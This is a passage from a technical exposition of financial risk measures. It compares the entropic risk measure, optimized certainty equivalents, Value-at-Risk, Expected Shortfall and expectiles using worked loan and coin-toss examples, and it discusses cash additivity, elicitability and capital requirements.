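O(X) = the minimum over Q of { E_Q[X] + E[φ(q/p)] }.

Ben-Tal and Teboulle call the penalty a φ-divergence. For exponential utility, φ(t) = (t log t − t + 1)/γ, and the penalty is relative entropy divided by γ. For the utility function with slopes 0.5 and 2, φ(t) is zero when t is between 0.5 and 2 and infinite otherwise. The chance of heads can then be anything from 1/4 to 3/4, and the lowest mean in that range is 25. The optimized certainty equivalent thus uses the curvature of u to set the penalty on alternative probabilities. It is cash additive because money enters linearly.

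### Where the three definitions agree

Let u(x) = (1 − exp(−γx))/γ with γ > 0, and let C be the ordinary certainty equivalent of X, so that E[exp(−γX)] = exp(−γC). The zero-utility equation is

exp(γz) E[exp(−γX)] = exp(γ(z − C)) = 1,

whose only solution is z = C. The optimized certainty equivalent is the maximum over m of

m + (1 − exp(γ(m − C)))/γ.

Since exp(y) ≥ 1 + y, with equality only at y = 0, this is at most m − (m − C) = C, and it equals C exactly when m = C. All three definitions therefore give 38.0 for the toss at γ = 0.01.

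The optimized certainty equivalent also depends on the scale of u. Doubling this utility function raises its value for every payoff by 30.7, so a sure zero would be worth 30.7. If γ is negative, the zero-utility value still equals C, but u(x) is above x everywhere except at 0 and the optimized certainty equivalent is infinite.

Linear utility, u(x) = x, makes all three equal to the mean. No other utility function makes the ordinary certainty equivalent agree with either of the others on every payoff, because the ordinary certainty equivalent would then be cash additive.

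For differentiable u with u(0) = 0 and u(x) ≤ x, the zero-utility value Z(X) and the optimized certainty equivalent agree for every payoff X only if u is exponential or linear. If they agree, m = Z(X) maximizes m + E[u(X − m)], so the derivative 1 − E[u′(X − m)] must be zero there. Hence E[u′(Y)] = 1 for every payoff Y with E[u(Y)] = 0. Applying this to payoffs with one gain and one loss shows that (u′(y) − 1)/u(y) is the same number, −γ, at every y other than 0. This gives u′ = 1 − γu, the differential equation that Cominetti and Torrico obtained from cash additivity, and its solutions are exponential or linear.

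### What is given up

The redefined values need not rank payoffs as expected utility does. Under the utility function with slopes 0.5 and 2, the toss for 100 or 0 has an expected utility of 25 and a sure 40 has a utility of 20, so an expected-utility maximiser takes the toss. The toss is worth 20 and 25 under the other two definitions, so both rank the sure 40 higher. Subtracting 50 from every payoff doesn't change that ranking, but the expected-utility maximiser now prefers the sure amount too, because −10 has a utility of −20 and the toss has an expected utility of −37.5.

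A different definition D cannot make other utility functions cash additive if it still ranks payoffs by expected utility and is normalised, meaning that D(c) = c for every sure amount c. Since X is exactly as good as the sure amount C(X), D(X) = D(C(X)) = C(X). So D is the ordinary certainty equivalent, which is cash additive only for linear and exponential utility.

The zero-utility value agrees with expected utility on whether a payoff is better than nothing, because Z(X) is positive exactly when E[u(X)] > u(0). The optimized certainty equivalent can disagree with expected utility on this. For example, a gamble that gains 90 or loses 25 with equal chances has an expected utility of −2.5 and a zero-utility value of −2. Its optimized certainty equivalent is 3.75, because setting aside 25 today covers the possible loss, and that 25 is counted at face value rather than through u.

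Denuit, Dhaene and colleagues (2006) hold in *Risk measurement with equivalent utility principles* that a risk measure should capture the decision maker's preferences. The zero-utility value does this only partly, because it captures what a person would pay from a fixed starting point but not how they would choose between payoffs.

The ticket's value also depends on the holder's other wealth. With logarithmic utility, the ticket that pays 100 on heads has the following values at two levels of other wealth. The optimized version uses utility measured from that wealth and rescaled to have slope 1 there.

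| Definition | Wealth 100 | Wealth 200 |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary certainty equivalent (selling price) | 41.4 | 44.9 |
| zero-utility value (buying price) | 38.2 | 43.8 |
| optimized certainty equivalent | 38.7 | 43.9 |

Under exponential utility, a sure amount has the same effect whether one counts it as part of the payoff or as part of the person's wealth. The redefined values are cash additive for sure amounts added to the payoff, but one still has to know the person's wealth to compute them.

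The starting point can be uncertain. Rockafellar (2018), in *Risk and Utility in the Duality Framework of Convex Analysis*, measures the utility of a payoff X relative to a benchmark B, such as a stock market index, by E[u(B + X)] − E[u(B)]. Replacing X by X − z and setting the difference to zero gives a price z that is still cash additive. This price is generally not law invariant, because a payoff that hedges the benchmark is worth more than an identically distributed payoff that moves with it.

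Optimising over m can also remove the penalty for risk. Let u(x) = x for x up to 1 and √x above, a concave function that bends only for gains. A position that gains 300 or loses 100 with equal chances has an ordinary certainty equivalent of −41.3 and a zero-utility value of −80.5. Its optimized certainty equivalent is 100, the mean, because spending 300 today turns every remaining outcome into zero or a loss, where u is linear. Herdegen and colleagues use a family of functions that includes this one to show that the optimized version needs stronger conditions on u to reject every position with a possible loss once the position is large enough. Utility must fall faster than any straight line as losses grow and rise more slowly than any straight line as gains grow, as exponential utility does when γ > 0.

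Pitera and Rásonyi also mention optimising c + C(X − c) over c, where C is the ordinary certainty equivalent. The result is cash additive by the same argument as before, with c shifted instead of m. But optimising over c amounts to choosing the level of wealth at which to evaluate the payoff. With slopes of 0.5 and 2, the maximum for every payoff is its mean, because a low enough c turns every outcome into a gain. Taking the minimum instead would value the toss for 100 or 0 at 20.

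### Heilpern's rank-dependent version

Heilpern (2003), in *A rank-dependent generalization of zero utility principle*, extended the insurance equation to weighted probabilities. As Sablik (2013), in *Additivity of insurance premium*, states it, an insurer with initial wealth s charges the premium H for a claim S that solves

u(s) = E_g[u(s + H − S)],

where E_g is the Choquet integral with weighting function g. In the notation for payoffs, with a starting wealth of 0, this becomes V(X − z) = u(0), where V is rank-dependent utility. The rank-dependent certainty equivalent solves u(c) = V(X) instead.

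Cash additivity restricts the utility function u in the rank-dependent certainty equivalent. The value z defined by Heilpern's equation, however, is cash additive for any u and w, because adding the same sure amount to the payoff and to z leaves the equation unchanged. With slopes of 0.5 and 2 again and w(p) = p², the rank-dependent certainty equivalent of the toss for 100 or 0 is 25. Subtracting 50 from both outcomes lowers it by 59.4, to −34.4, but lowers Heilpern's value by exactly 50, from 7.7 to −42.3.

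The two definitions agree for every w when utility is linear or exponential. With exponential utility, V(X − z) = 0 means that the weighted average of exp(−γ(X − z)) is 1. Solving for z gives the exponential rank-dependent certainty equivalent, which is 17.2 for the toss at γ = 0.01.

Tsanakas and Desli note that the general rank-dependent premium gives a convex risk measure when u is concave and w is convex. The proof for the unweighted zero-utility value also works here, because under these conditions V is the lowest expected utility over a set of models, which makes it concave. Sablik asks which utility and weighting functions also make Heilpern's premium additive over independent claims.

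### Axioms based on a fair coin

Ben-Tal and Teboulle started from the formula for the optimized certainty equivalent. Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten (2026), in *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents*, derive the formula from three axioms on a valuation rule C. They work with losses. Restated for payoffs, the axioms are as follows.

*Strong risk aversion* means that a mean-preserving spread never raises the value of a payoff. It implies law invariance, because two payoffs with the same distribution count as spreads of each other.

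*Normalisation.* A sure amount is worth itself.

*Fair-coin compensation.* An independent fair coin selects one of two payoffs, X or Y. The recipient pays an amount a if the coin selects X and receives a if it selects Y, where a may be negative. The supremum of this arrangement's value over all a is (C(X) + C(Y))/2.

The new axiom, fair-coin compensation, concerns two institutions that use the same risk measure and must each take one of two indivisible positions. Tossing a coin treats them equally but exposes each to the chance of getting the worse position. They can reduce that risk by agreeing beforehand on a side payment that depends on the coin. The axiom requires that they can bring the cost of random assignment as close to zero as they like by choosing a suitable side payment.

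Suppose one position pays 100 or 0 on a coin toss, the other pays a sure 100, and both institutions use the entropic measure with γ = 0.01. Separately, the positions are worth 38.0 and 100, an average of 69.0. If a second coin toss decides who gets which position and there is no side payment, each institution has a 3/4 chance of 100, which is worth only 64.3. If whoever gets the sure 100 pays the other 31.0, both positions are worth 69.0, and so is the coin toss between them.

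Every optimized certainty equivalent satisfies the axiom, and the proof is short. For any side payment a and any amount m spent today, the total for the random assignment is

½{(m + a) + E[u(X − (m + a))]} + ½{(m − a) + E[u(Y − (m − a))]}.

The two expressions in braces are at most O(X) and O(Y). Both reach these bounds when m and a are chosen so that m + a is the best amount for X and m − a is the best amount for Y. If no best amounts exist, both expressions can still be brought arbitrarily close to their bounds.

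The main theorem is that the three axioms hold if and only if C is the optimized certainty equivalent for some concave u with u(0) = 0 and u(x) ≤ x. It applies to all bounded payoffs on a probability space rich enough to produce any distribution. The function u may equal −∞ for some amounts and need not be increasing. Unless C is the mean, two such functions u and v give the same C only if v(x) = u(x − k) + k for some constant k. If u(x) < x for all x ≠ 0, no other function gives the same C.

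The theorem implies both cash additivity and a preference for diversification, although neither is an axiom. Adding monotonicity as an axiom restricts u to nondecreasing functions, which gives the class that Ben-Tal and Teboulle originally defined. That class includes Expected Shortfall, while the mean minus a multiple of the variance belongs only to the larger class without monotonicity.

Fair-coin compensation excludes many rules that are cash additive and favour diversification. One is the average of the entropic certainty equivalents at γ = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, which is additive for independent payoffs. Suppose the coin assigns either nothing or a second toss that pays 100 or 0. The best side payment is 19.0 for the component with γ = 0.01 and 3.5 for the component with γ = 0.1. No single payment is best for both, so the average reaches at most 10.7, but the axiom requires 11.2. Blier-Wong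 and colleagues give a similar example with two Expected Shortfalls and prove that Value-at-Risk also violates the axiom.

They recommend fair-coin compensation for regulatory risk measures. The case is strongest where institutions assign positions by lot and can enforce a side payment. It is weaker for a single investor, who has no one to trade with on the coin toss. For that investor, a loss of about half a unit in this example is not obviously a mistake.

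Any one of the four axioms, including monotonicity, can fail while the other three hold. For example, twice the mean violates only normalisation, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance violates only monotonicity.

A further axiom, *fair-coin independence*, requires that for any payoffs X, Y and Z, X is at least as good as Y if and only if a fair coin toss between X and Z is at least as good as one between Y and Z. Blier-Wong and colleagues prove that a rule satisfies this and the other four axioms exactly when it is the entropic certainty equivalent for some finite γ ≥ 0, with γ = 0 giving the mean.

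The rule with slopes 0.5 and 2 violates fair-coin independence, which is the independence axiom of expected utility restricted to even chances. Under this rule, a sure 26 ranks above the toss for 100 or 0, which is worth 25. If a fair coin then decides whether the person receives the chosen option or nothing, the sure 26 becomes an even chance of 26, worth 6.5, and the toss becomes a 1/4 chance of 100, worth 12.5, so the ranking reverses. Optimized certainty equivalents that satisfy fair-coin independence must again rank payoffs by expected utility while being cash additive, which is possible only with linear or exponential utility.

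## How does the entropic risk measure compare with Value-at-Risk, Expected Shortfall and others?

A lender holds a loan that loses 100 with probability 0.04 and otherwise breaks even. At γ = 0.01, the entropic risk measure gives a capital requirement of 6.6, above the expected loss of 4. Value-at-Risk at the 5 per cent level gives 0, and Expected Shortfall at the same level gives 80. All three are cash additive, so the differences come from their other properties.

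### Six other measures

Below, the level α is the share of outcomes that counts as the tail. We set it to 5 per cent, which many sources call the 95 per cent level.

*Value-at-Risk* is the smallest amount of capital that keeps the probability of a larger loss at or below α:

VaR_α(X) = −inf{x : P(X ≤ x) > α}.

*Expected Shortfall*, also known as Conditional Value-at-Risk, averages Value-at-Risk over all levels up to α:

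ES_α(X) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_s(X) ds.

For a continuous distribution, this is the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases.

A *distortion risk measure* is the negative of the rank-dependent value with linear utility:

ρ(X) = ∫₋∞^0 [1 − w(P(X > t))] dt − ∫₀^∞ w(P(X > t)) dt.

Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall are both special cases.

*Mean–variance* uses ρ(X) = −E[X] + (γ/2)Var[X], which matches the first two terms of the series for the entropic measure.

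The *expectile* at level τ is the amount e that solves

τE[max(X − e, 0)] = (1 − τ)E[max(e − X, 0)],

and the risk measure is −e, with τ below 1/2. At τ = 0.2, the expected gain above e must be four times the expected shortfall below it. This expectile is therefore the zero-utility value for the utility function with slopes 0.5 and 2.

*Entropic Value-at-Risk* adds a surcharge to the entropic measure ρ_γ and chooses the γ that makes the total smallest:

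EVaR_α(X) = inf over γ > 0 of { ρ_γ(X) + log(1/α)/γ }.

Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti (2017) explain in *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk* that entropic Value-at-Risk is the best upper bound on Value-at-Risk that the Chernoff inequality can give. By this inequality, the probability of losing at least c is at most exp(−γc)E[exp(−γX)]. Setting this bound equal to α and solving for c gives the expression in braces.

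Entropic Value-at-Risk is also at least as large as Expected Shortfall. It is the largest expected loss over distributions whose relative entropy is at most log(1/α), which is about 3.0 when α = 0.05. Expected Shortfall is the largest expected loss over distributions that multiply no probability by more than 1/α. Relative entropy is the average logarithm of those multiples, so every distribution allowed for Expected Shortfall is also allowed for Entropic Value-at-Risk.

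The table gives the capital for one loan, for two independent loans, and for one loan of twice the size. The entropic and mean–variance rows use γ = 0.01.

| Measure | One loan | Two independent loans | One double loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-at-Risk | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Expected Shortfall | 80 | 103.2 | 160 |
| distortion, w(p) = p² | 7.8 | 15.4 | 15.7 |
| mean–variance | 5.9 | 11.8 | 15.7 |
| expectile, τ = 0.2 | 14.3 | 25.9 | 28.6 |
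| Entropic Value-at-Risk | 97.1 | 132.0 | 194.2 |
| entropic | 6.6 | 13.3 | 22.8 |

### The properties

*What is the best risk measure in practice?* (Emmer, Kratz and Tasche, 2013) compares variance, Value-at-Risk, Expected Shortfall and expectiles property by property. The next table covers a wider set of measures. Its distortion row assumes a continuous, convex w other than w(p) = p. A measure is elicitable if one can score forecasts of it against outcomes in a way that rewards accuracy.

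| Measure | Monotone | Cash additive | Convex | Positively homogeneous | Comonotonically additive | Independently additive | Elicitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-at-Risk | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Expected Shortfall | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| distortion | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| mean–variance | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
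| expectile, τ < 1/2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Entropic Value-at-Risk | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| entropic, γ > 0 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

Value-at-Risk is not convex because it can penalise diversification. At the 5 per cent level, for example, one loan needs no capital because its chance of a loss is below 5 per cent. A portfolio made up of half of each of two such independent loans has a 7.8 per cent chance of losing at least 50, so it needs 50 in capital. Emmer and colleagues list cases where Value-at-Risk cannot penalise diversification, including normal payoffs at any level below one half.

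Mean–variance fails monotonicity, as the toss for 100 or 0 showed, because a very good outcome raises the variance. Raising an outcome x that has probability p changes the score E[X] − (γ/2)Var[X] at the rate p(1 − γ(x − E[X])), which is negative when x is more than 1/γ above the mean.

Monotonicity in the table allows ties. At the 5 per cent level, the toss for 100 or 0 has a Value-at-Risk, an Expected Shortfall and an Entropic Value-at-Risk of 0, the same as receiving nothing for certain. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti point out that no measure bounded below by Value-at-Risk can avoid such ties, because Value-at-Risk equals the worst loss when the worst outcome has a probability above α. When that probability is below α, gains outside the tail lower Entropic Value-at-Risk but may not change the other two. Such gains always lower the entropic risk measure, which is −38.0 for the toss.

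Two of the coherent measures are not comonotonically additive. We can see this by adding a second loan that loses 100 with probability 0.1, including whenever the first loan fails, so neither loan hedges the other.

| Measure | First loan | Second loan | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Shortfall | 80 | 100 | 180 | 180 |
| expectile, τ = 0.2 | 14.3 | 30.8 | 45.1 | 43.1 |
| Entropic Value-at-Risk | 97.1 | 100 | 197.1 | 195.3 |
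| entropic | 6.6 | 15.9 | 22.5 | 30.6 |

Entropic Value-at-Risk gives a small discount because no single distribution is the worst for both loans. The worst distributions for the second loan put all the probability on its failure. The worst distribution for the first leaves about 3 per cent of the probability spread over every other case, including those where neither loan fails. *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"* (2015) places Entropic Value-at-Risk between two comonotonically additive measures. Emmer and colleagues warn that using measures like the expectile can lead to underestimating a lack of diversification. The entropic risk measure errs in the opposite direction by adding a charge for holding both loans.

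For normal payoffs, Value-at-Risk, Expected Shortfall, expectiles and Entropic Value-at-Risk each equal the negative mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. They are therefore not additive for independent payoffs, for the same reason as the driver's score for routes.

### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

Suppose two analysts forecast the 5 per cent quantile of tomorrow's payoff every day for a year. Each forecast receives a penalty of 0.95 for each unit by which the payoff falls below it, or 0.05 for each unit by which the payoff exceeds it. The expected penalty is lowest when the forecast is the true quantile, so the analyst with the lower average penalty has the better record. In *Coherence and elicitability*, Ziegel (2013) requires any elicitable measure to have a score of this kind, whose expected value is lowest only when the forecast is the true value of the measure.

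The certainty equivalent under exponential utility has such a score. For a forecast c and an outcome x, use

(exp(−γc) − exp(−γx))².

The mean minimizes expected squared error, so the best forecast c satisfies exp(−γc) = E[exp(−γX)], which defines the certainty equivalent. The score for expectiles is squared error weighted by τ for outcomes above the forecast and by 1 − τ for outcomes below it.

Expected Shortfall has no such score. Ziegel's proof uses Kent Osband's test. If a forecast of 80 minimises the expected score under two distributions, it also minimises the expected score under any lottery between them, because the lottery's expected score is an average of the other two. An elicitable measure that equals 80 for both distributions must therefore equal 80 for the lottery. A sure loss of 80 and the loan both have an Expected Shortfall of 80. An even lottery between them loses 100 with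 probability 0.02 and 80 with probability 0.5, so its Expected Shortfall, the average of its worst 5 per cent of cases, is 88.

Mean–variance fails the same test. A lottery between two payoffs with equal scores but different means has extra variance from the difference in means, so its score is lower than theirs. Spectral measures are the distortion measures with convex w. Ziegel proves that the expected loss is the only elicitable spectral measure, and that expectiles are the only elicitable law-invariant coherent measures. A regulator who wants coherence, comonotonic additivity and elicitability can therefore use only the expected loss.

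A score yields two numbers, the forecast that minimizes the expected score and the minimum expected score itself. For the score behind Expected Shortfall, the best forecast is Value-at-Risk and the minimum is Expected Shortfall. Blier-Wong and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Paul Embrechts and colleagues that the entropic measures are the only risk measures that can be both a best forecast and a minimum expected score.

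It is less clear how much elicitability matters in practice. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, replaced Value-at-Risk with Expected Shortfall for market risk even though Expected Shortfall is not elicitable. Emmer and colleagues find Expected Shortfall a good measure despite this, and see too little evidence to replace it with expectiles in all cases. For continuous distributions, one can forecast it in two steps, first the quantile and then the mean loss beyond it. They also suggest using four quantiles to check it.

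*On E-Backtesting* (Oestmann and Dickhaus, 2026) analyses a newer method that tests one bank's forecasts day by day. The method keeps a running score that starts at 1 and does not tend to grow if the bank's capital is sufficient. If the supervisor rejects the bank's model when the score reaches 20, the chance of ever rejecting a sound model is at most 1 in 20. This test can detect a forecaster who understates risk. Ranking two competing forecasters is harder, and elicitability is useful for that.

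### A normal payoff

For a normal payoff with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti give formulas for the three tail measures. At the 5 per cent level they are

VaR = −μ + 1.645σ, ES = −μ + 2.063σ, EVaR = −μ + 2.448σ.

The last multiple is √(2 log 20). The entropic measure is −μ + γσ²/2, so its charge above −μ grows with the variance. The table shows the four charges for γ = 0.01.

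| σ | Value-at-Risk | Expected Shortfall | Entropic Value-at-Risk | Entropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 82.2 | 103.1 | 122.4 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 164.5 | 206.3 | 244.8 | 50 |
| 200 | 329.0 | 412.5 | 489.5 | 200 |
| 400 | 657.9 | 825.1 | 979.1 | 800 |

Doubling the position doubles the first three charges and quadruples the entropic charge. The entropic charge is the smallest of the four when σ is below 329. It exceeds Value-at-Risk above that level and Entropic Value-at-Risk above about 490.

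Entropic Value-at-Risk is derived from the formula for the entropic risk measure, but it grows only in proportion to the size of the position, because the minimisation chooses γ anew for each position. For a normal payoff with standard deviation σ, the minimising γ at the 95% level is 2.448/σ, so doubling the position halves γ.

The 5 per cent expectile gives a charge of only 1.140σ. *Estimation risk in conditional expectiles* (2026) states that expectiles lie below both Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall at the same level, however thick the tails. The loan is an exception, since its 5 per cent expectile gives a charge of 44.2 and its Value-at-Risk is 0.

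### Should twice the position need twice the capital?

In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four axioms: monotonicity, cash additivity, positive homogeneity and subadditivity. Subadditivity means that two positions held together never need more capital than the sum of what each needs alone. The entropic risk measure violates positive homogeneity and subadditivity.

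One argument for subadditivity is that without it, a lender can reduce the capital it must hold by splitting a loan between companies. Under the entropic measure at γ = 0.01, the double loan needs capital of 22.8. If the lender moves half of it to a second company, the two companies need 13.3 in total. If the loan is split equally among a hundred companies, the total falls to 8.1, barely above the expected loss of 8, although the loan is as risky as before.

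Positive homogeneity also helps in dividing capital among business lines. Emmer and colleagues assign each line the rate at which total capital rises as that line expands. For a positively homogeneous measure, these contributions add up to the total. For the entropic measure, their sum exceeds the total by the relative entropy of the tilted distribution divided by γ. In the toss, the contributions add up to −26.9 and the capital requirement is −38.0, so someone using the entropic measure needs another way to share out the difference of 11.1.

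The main objection is that large positions can carry extra liquidity risk, because a firm with a very large loss may have to raise cash quickly by selling assets at a poor price. Castagnoli, Cattelan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Star-shaped Risk Measures* that Artzner and colleagues accepted this reasoning and argued that ρ(2X) should be at least 2ρ(X). But subadditivity gives ρ(2X) ≤ 2ρ(X), so the two inequalities force equality and leave no extra charge for liquidity risk. This concern led Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied, and separately Marco Frittelli and Emanuela Rosazza Gianin, to replace subadditivity and positive homogeneity with convexity.

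Castagnoli and colleagues keep only the liquidity condition, that multiplying a position by more than 1 raises its capital requirement at least in proportion. Both Value-at-Risk and the convex measures satisfy this condition, and every measure that satisfies it is the minimum of a family of convex measures. In their example, a dealer must clear a trade through one of several clearing houses. Each house sets its margin with a convex measure, so large positions require more margin per unit. The dealer picks the cheapest house, and the resulting margin satisfies the liquidity condition but need not be convex.

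A second objection is that subadditivity can release too much capital when firms merge. Consider two independent loans that each lose 100 with probability 0.1. Under Expected Shortfall, two separate lenders hold 100 each and can cover any loss. After a merger they need only 120, and with probability 0.01 they lose 200 and are 80 short. *Can a Coherent Risk Measure Be Too Subadditive?* proposes an additional condition to protect the regulator, and finds that Value-at-Risk, at a suitable confidence level, satisfies it and is the most efficient requirement under a cost function. For example, if a unit of capital costs 5 per cent as much as a unit of uncovered loss, adding capital is worthwhile as long as the chance of needing it exceeds 5 per cent, so the most efficient amount is the Value-at-Risk.

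Under the entropic measure, merging independent positions leaves total capital unchanged. According to Tsanakas and Desli, merging raises the total if the positions tend to do badly together and lowers it if one tends to do well when the other does badly. This happens because the expectation of exp(−γX) × exp(−γY) is greater than the product of the separate expectations in the first case and less in the second. Jan Dhaene and colleagues defended this pattern by arguing that pooling positively dependent risks makes a portfolio riskier. Tsanakas and Desli consider it too strict for small portfolios.

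### Lundberg's bound and the choice of γ

The splitting argument assumes that both companies use the same γ. The theory of insurance ruin, which goes back to Filip Lundberg, gives a reason why they should not. It limits to exp(−γS) the chance that an insurer with a starting surplus S is ever ruined, if the insurer charges the entropic premium for claims that are independent from year to year with the same distribution. To prove the bound, let c be that premium, so that

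E[exp(γ(claims − c))] = 1.

Each year, the quantity exp(−γ × surplus) is multiplied by a random factor with mean 1, so its expected value stays at exp(−γS), where S is the starting surplus. If the surplus falls below zero, the quantity exceeds 1. Ville's inequality, which also limits false alarms in the test of Expected Shortfall, implies that the probability of this ever happening is at most exp(−γS).

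For an insurer that covers one new loan each year, the entropic premium at γ = 0.01 is 6.65. If the insurer charged only the expected loss of 4, it would be certain to face ruin eventually, however large its surplus. Value-at-Risk at 5 per cent limits the probability of a shortfall in a single period, whereas the entropic premium limits the probability of ruin over all future years.

One can also start from a tolerated probability of ruin ε and solve for γ:

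γ = log(1/ε)/S.

With ε = 1 per cent, a surplus of 500 gives γ = 0.0092 and a surplus of 5,000 gives 0.00092. Tsanakas and Desli use this to guide calibration and conclude that γ should depend on the company.

This choice of γ removes the gain from splitting. If a company splits its business and its surplus in half, each half has twice the original γ. By the scaling rule for the entropic measure, half the position at twice the risk aversion needs exactly half the capital, so the total is unchanged. Likewise, doubling both the business and the surplus doubles the capital. Doubling the position while the surplus stays the same still more than doubles the capital needed, consistent with the liquidity argument. But a regulator would have to set γ separately for every company and update it as surpluses change.

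### Thick tails and small samples

The entropic risk measure, like Lundberg's bound, requires losses with thin tails. For a lognormal loss, it is infinite for every positive γ, and so is Entropic Value-at-Risk. Value-at-Risk is finite for any distribution, while Expected Shortfall and expectiles need only a finite mean. For the lognormal loss 100 × exp(Z), where Z is standard normal, Value-at-Risk at the 95% level is 518 and Expected Shortfall is 856.

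Capping the loss makes the entropic measure finite, but its value then depends mostly on the cap. If the cap is 10,000, the chance of reaching it is about two in a million, yet at γ = 0.01 this chance alone raises the requirement above 8,600. Expected Shortfall changes by only about 0.1. A user of the entropic measure therefore needs a reliable estimate of the largest possible loss, which is often the hardest quantity to estimate from the data.

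Even with thin tails, the entropic risk measure is hard to estimate when γ is large. The natural estimate replaces the expectation with an average over observed losses. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (Sadana, Delage and Georghiou, 2024) shows that this estimate is too low on average. The logarithm is concave, so the expected logarithm of the sample average is below the logarithm of the true mean.

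In one simulation, an insurer's losses follow a gamma distribution with shape 10, scale 0.24 and mean 2.4. The true entropic premium is finite for γ below 1/0.24, or about 4.2. At γ = 2 it is 3.27, but the estimate from 500 observations is still substantially too low, because almost all samples miss the rare large losses that determine the mean of exp(γ × loss). The average of exp(γ × loss) over 500 observations has a standard deviation about 630 times its true mean.

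*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) bounds the size of this bias for payoffs between 0 and 1. To leading order, the bound for m observations is 0.37/m at γ = 1 and 543/m at γ = 5. It grows roughly like exp(2γ)/γ, though the actual bias can be smaller. Expected Shortfall also becomes harder to estimate as the tail share shrinks, since fewer observations fall in the tail.

Resampling the observed data does not fully correct the bias, because the resamples contain no losses larger than those already seen. Sadana and colleagues instead fit a mixture of normal distributions, with attention to the tail, and simulate from it to estimate how far the original estimate falls short. They apply the correction to an insurer that covers many households against correlated losses and must choose how cautious its model should be. If the insurer chooses by testing on held-out data without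 the correction, it can face much higher risk on new data. With the correction, it charges homeowners a higher, more accurate premium.

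## Is cash additivity a reasonable demand on people and institutions?

For a bank or an insurer, cash additivity means that one more unit of cash lowers the capital requirement by one unit. This follows from the purpose of a capital requirement, and the main objections concern what counts as cash. For a person, the same equation means that becoming richer never changes which risks they are willing to take. That is an empirical claim, and most of the evidence is against it, but one can reject it and still accept cash additivity for capital requirements.

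### Capital today and money next year

A position is acceptable when it needs no further capital. Cash additivity guarantees that adding the required capital ρ(X) makes X acceptable, because ρ(X + ρ(X)) = ρ(X) − ρ(X) = 0. El Karoui and Ravanelli (2007), in *Cash Sub-additive Risk Measures and Interest Rate Ambiguity*, point out that this argument requires the capital and the payoff to be in the same unit. A supervisor collects capital today, but the position may pay out next year. Discounting the payoff solves the problem only if the supervisor knows what next year's money is worth today.

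Suppose the supervisor thinks that a unit of next year's money could be worth anything from 0.90 to 0.98 today, and assumes the worst, valuing gains at 0.90 and losses at 0.98. A position that gains or loses 100 with equal chances then counts as a gain of 90 or a loss of 98, and its entropic risk at γ = 0.01 is 42.9. Adding a sure 100 to next year's payoff changes the outcomes to 180 or 0 in today's money and lowers the entropic risk by 96.9, to −54.0. Adding 100 in cash today would have lowered it by exactly 100.

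El Karoui and Ravanelli therefore replace cash additivity with *cash subadditivity*:

ρ(X + m) ≥ ρ(X) − m for every m ≥ 0.

Under a cash-subadditive risk measure, a sure amount added to the future payoff may lower today's capital requirement by less than its face value, but never by more. These measures are also monotone and convex. Their dual formula takes a worst case over models, as in the cash-additive case, but the probabilities in a model can add up to less than 1. The missing part represents either discounting or a chance of default.

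Default raises the same difficulty, because a promise to pay m is not worth m if the other party might fail. El Karoui and Ravanelli handle this by adding default to the list of possible outcomes. If a position pays X without default and x in default, they define its risk as ρ(X − x) − x. Adding m to both X and x lowers this risk by exactly m, so cash additivity holds when the extra money arrives even in default. It also holds, with a conversion factor, if the market sells a safe bond that pays one unit next year and the bond's value under the risk measure is its market price. Each extra unit of next year's money then lowers today's requirement by that price. The objection applies to promises of future money and does not affect the argument for cash in hand.

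### Margins that ignore gains

A clearing house stands between traders and may have to cover a trader's loss if the trader defaults, but the trader keeps any gains. Cont, Deguest and He (2011), in *Loss-based risk measures*, argue that the margin a clearing house demands should therefore depend only on losses, so that ρ(X) = ρ(min(X, 0)). Such a rule cannot be cash additive, because a position that never loses needs a margin of 0, and adding 100 to it leaves the margin at 0 instead of lowering it to −100.

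The Chicago Mercantile Exchange uses a rule of this kind, called SPAN, which sets the margin at the largest loss across a list of scenarios, or at zero if no scenario produces a loss. Cont and colleagues note that SPAN helped motivate the axioms of Artzner and colleagues, even though it violates one of them.

Cont and colleagues also consider a restricted requirement, *cash-loss additivity*. If a position never gains, so that X ≤ 0, then withdrawing an amount a ≥ 0 must raise the risk by exactly a:

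ρ(X − a) = ρ(X) + a.

A convex loss-based measure has this property exactly when it is an ordinary convex risk measure applied to the losses alone. Among certainty equivalents of losses, only the entropic one and the expected loss have the property, and they are also the only two that satisfy full cash additivity. For example, a position that loses 100 or nothing with equal probability has an entropic margin of 62.0 at γ = 0.01, and withdrawing 50 raises the margin by 50, to 112.0.

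A margin rule that ignores gains can still require enough capital. Under SPAN, adding the margin to the position removes the largest loss, so the new margin is zero. The entropic version lacks this property. If a position gains or loses 100 with equal chances, its margin is again 62.0, but adding 62.0 leaves a possible loss of 38.0 and a new margin of 20.8. A clearing house that uses the entropic version has to treat the margin as a separate deposit, because adding that amount of cash to the position does not make it safe.

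Cash additivity can also fail when a measure applies stricter standards to moderate losses than to extreme ones. *Lambda Rényi entropic value-at-risk* (Zou, 2026) studies measures whose confidence level depends on the size of the loss, and shows that the new measure in this family is cash additive only if the level is constant. The version based on Value-at-Risk gives the simplest example. Suppose a supervisor tolerates a 1 per cent chance of losses exceeding capital when capital is below 100, and a 5 per cent chance when it is 100 or more. A position that loses 150 with probability 0.03 then needs capital of 100, the lowest level at which a 3 per cent chance is tolerated. Adding 60 in cash reduces the possible loss to 90, but the requirement falls by only 10, to 90. Adding the full 100 still leaves a requirement of 50, so the requirement is no longer the amount of cash that makes the position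 acceptable.

### Does risk aversion change with wealth?

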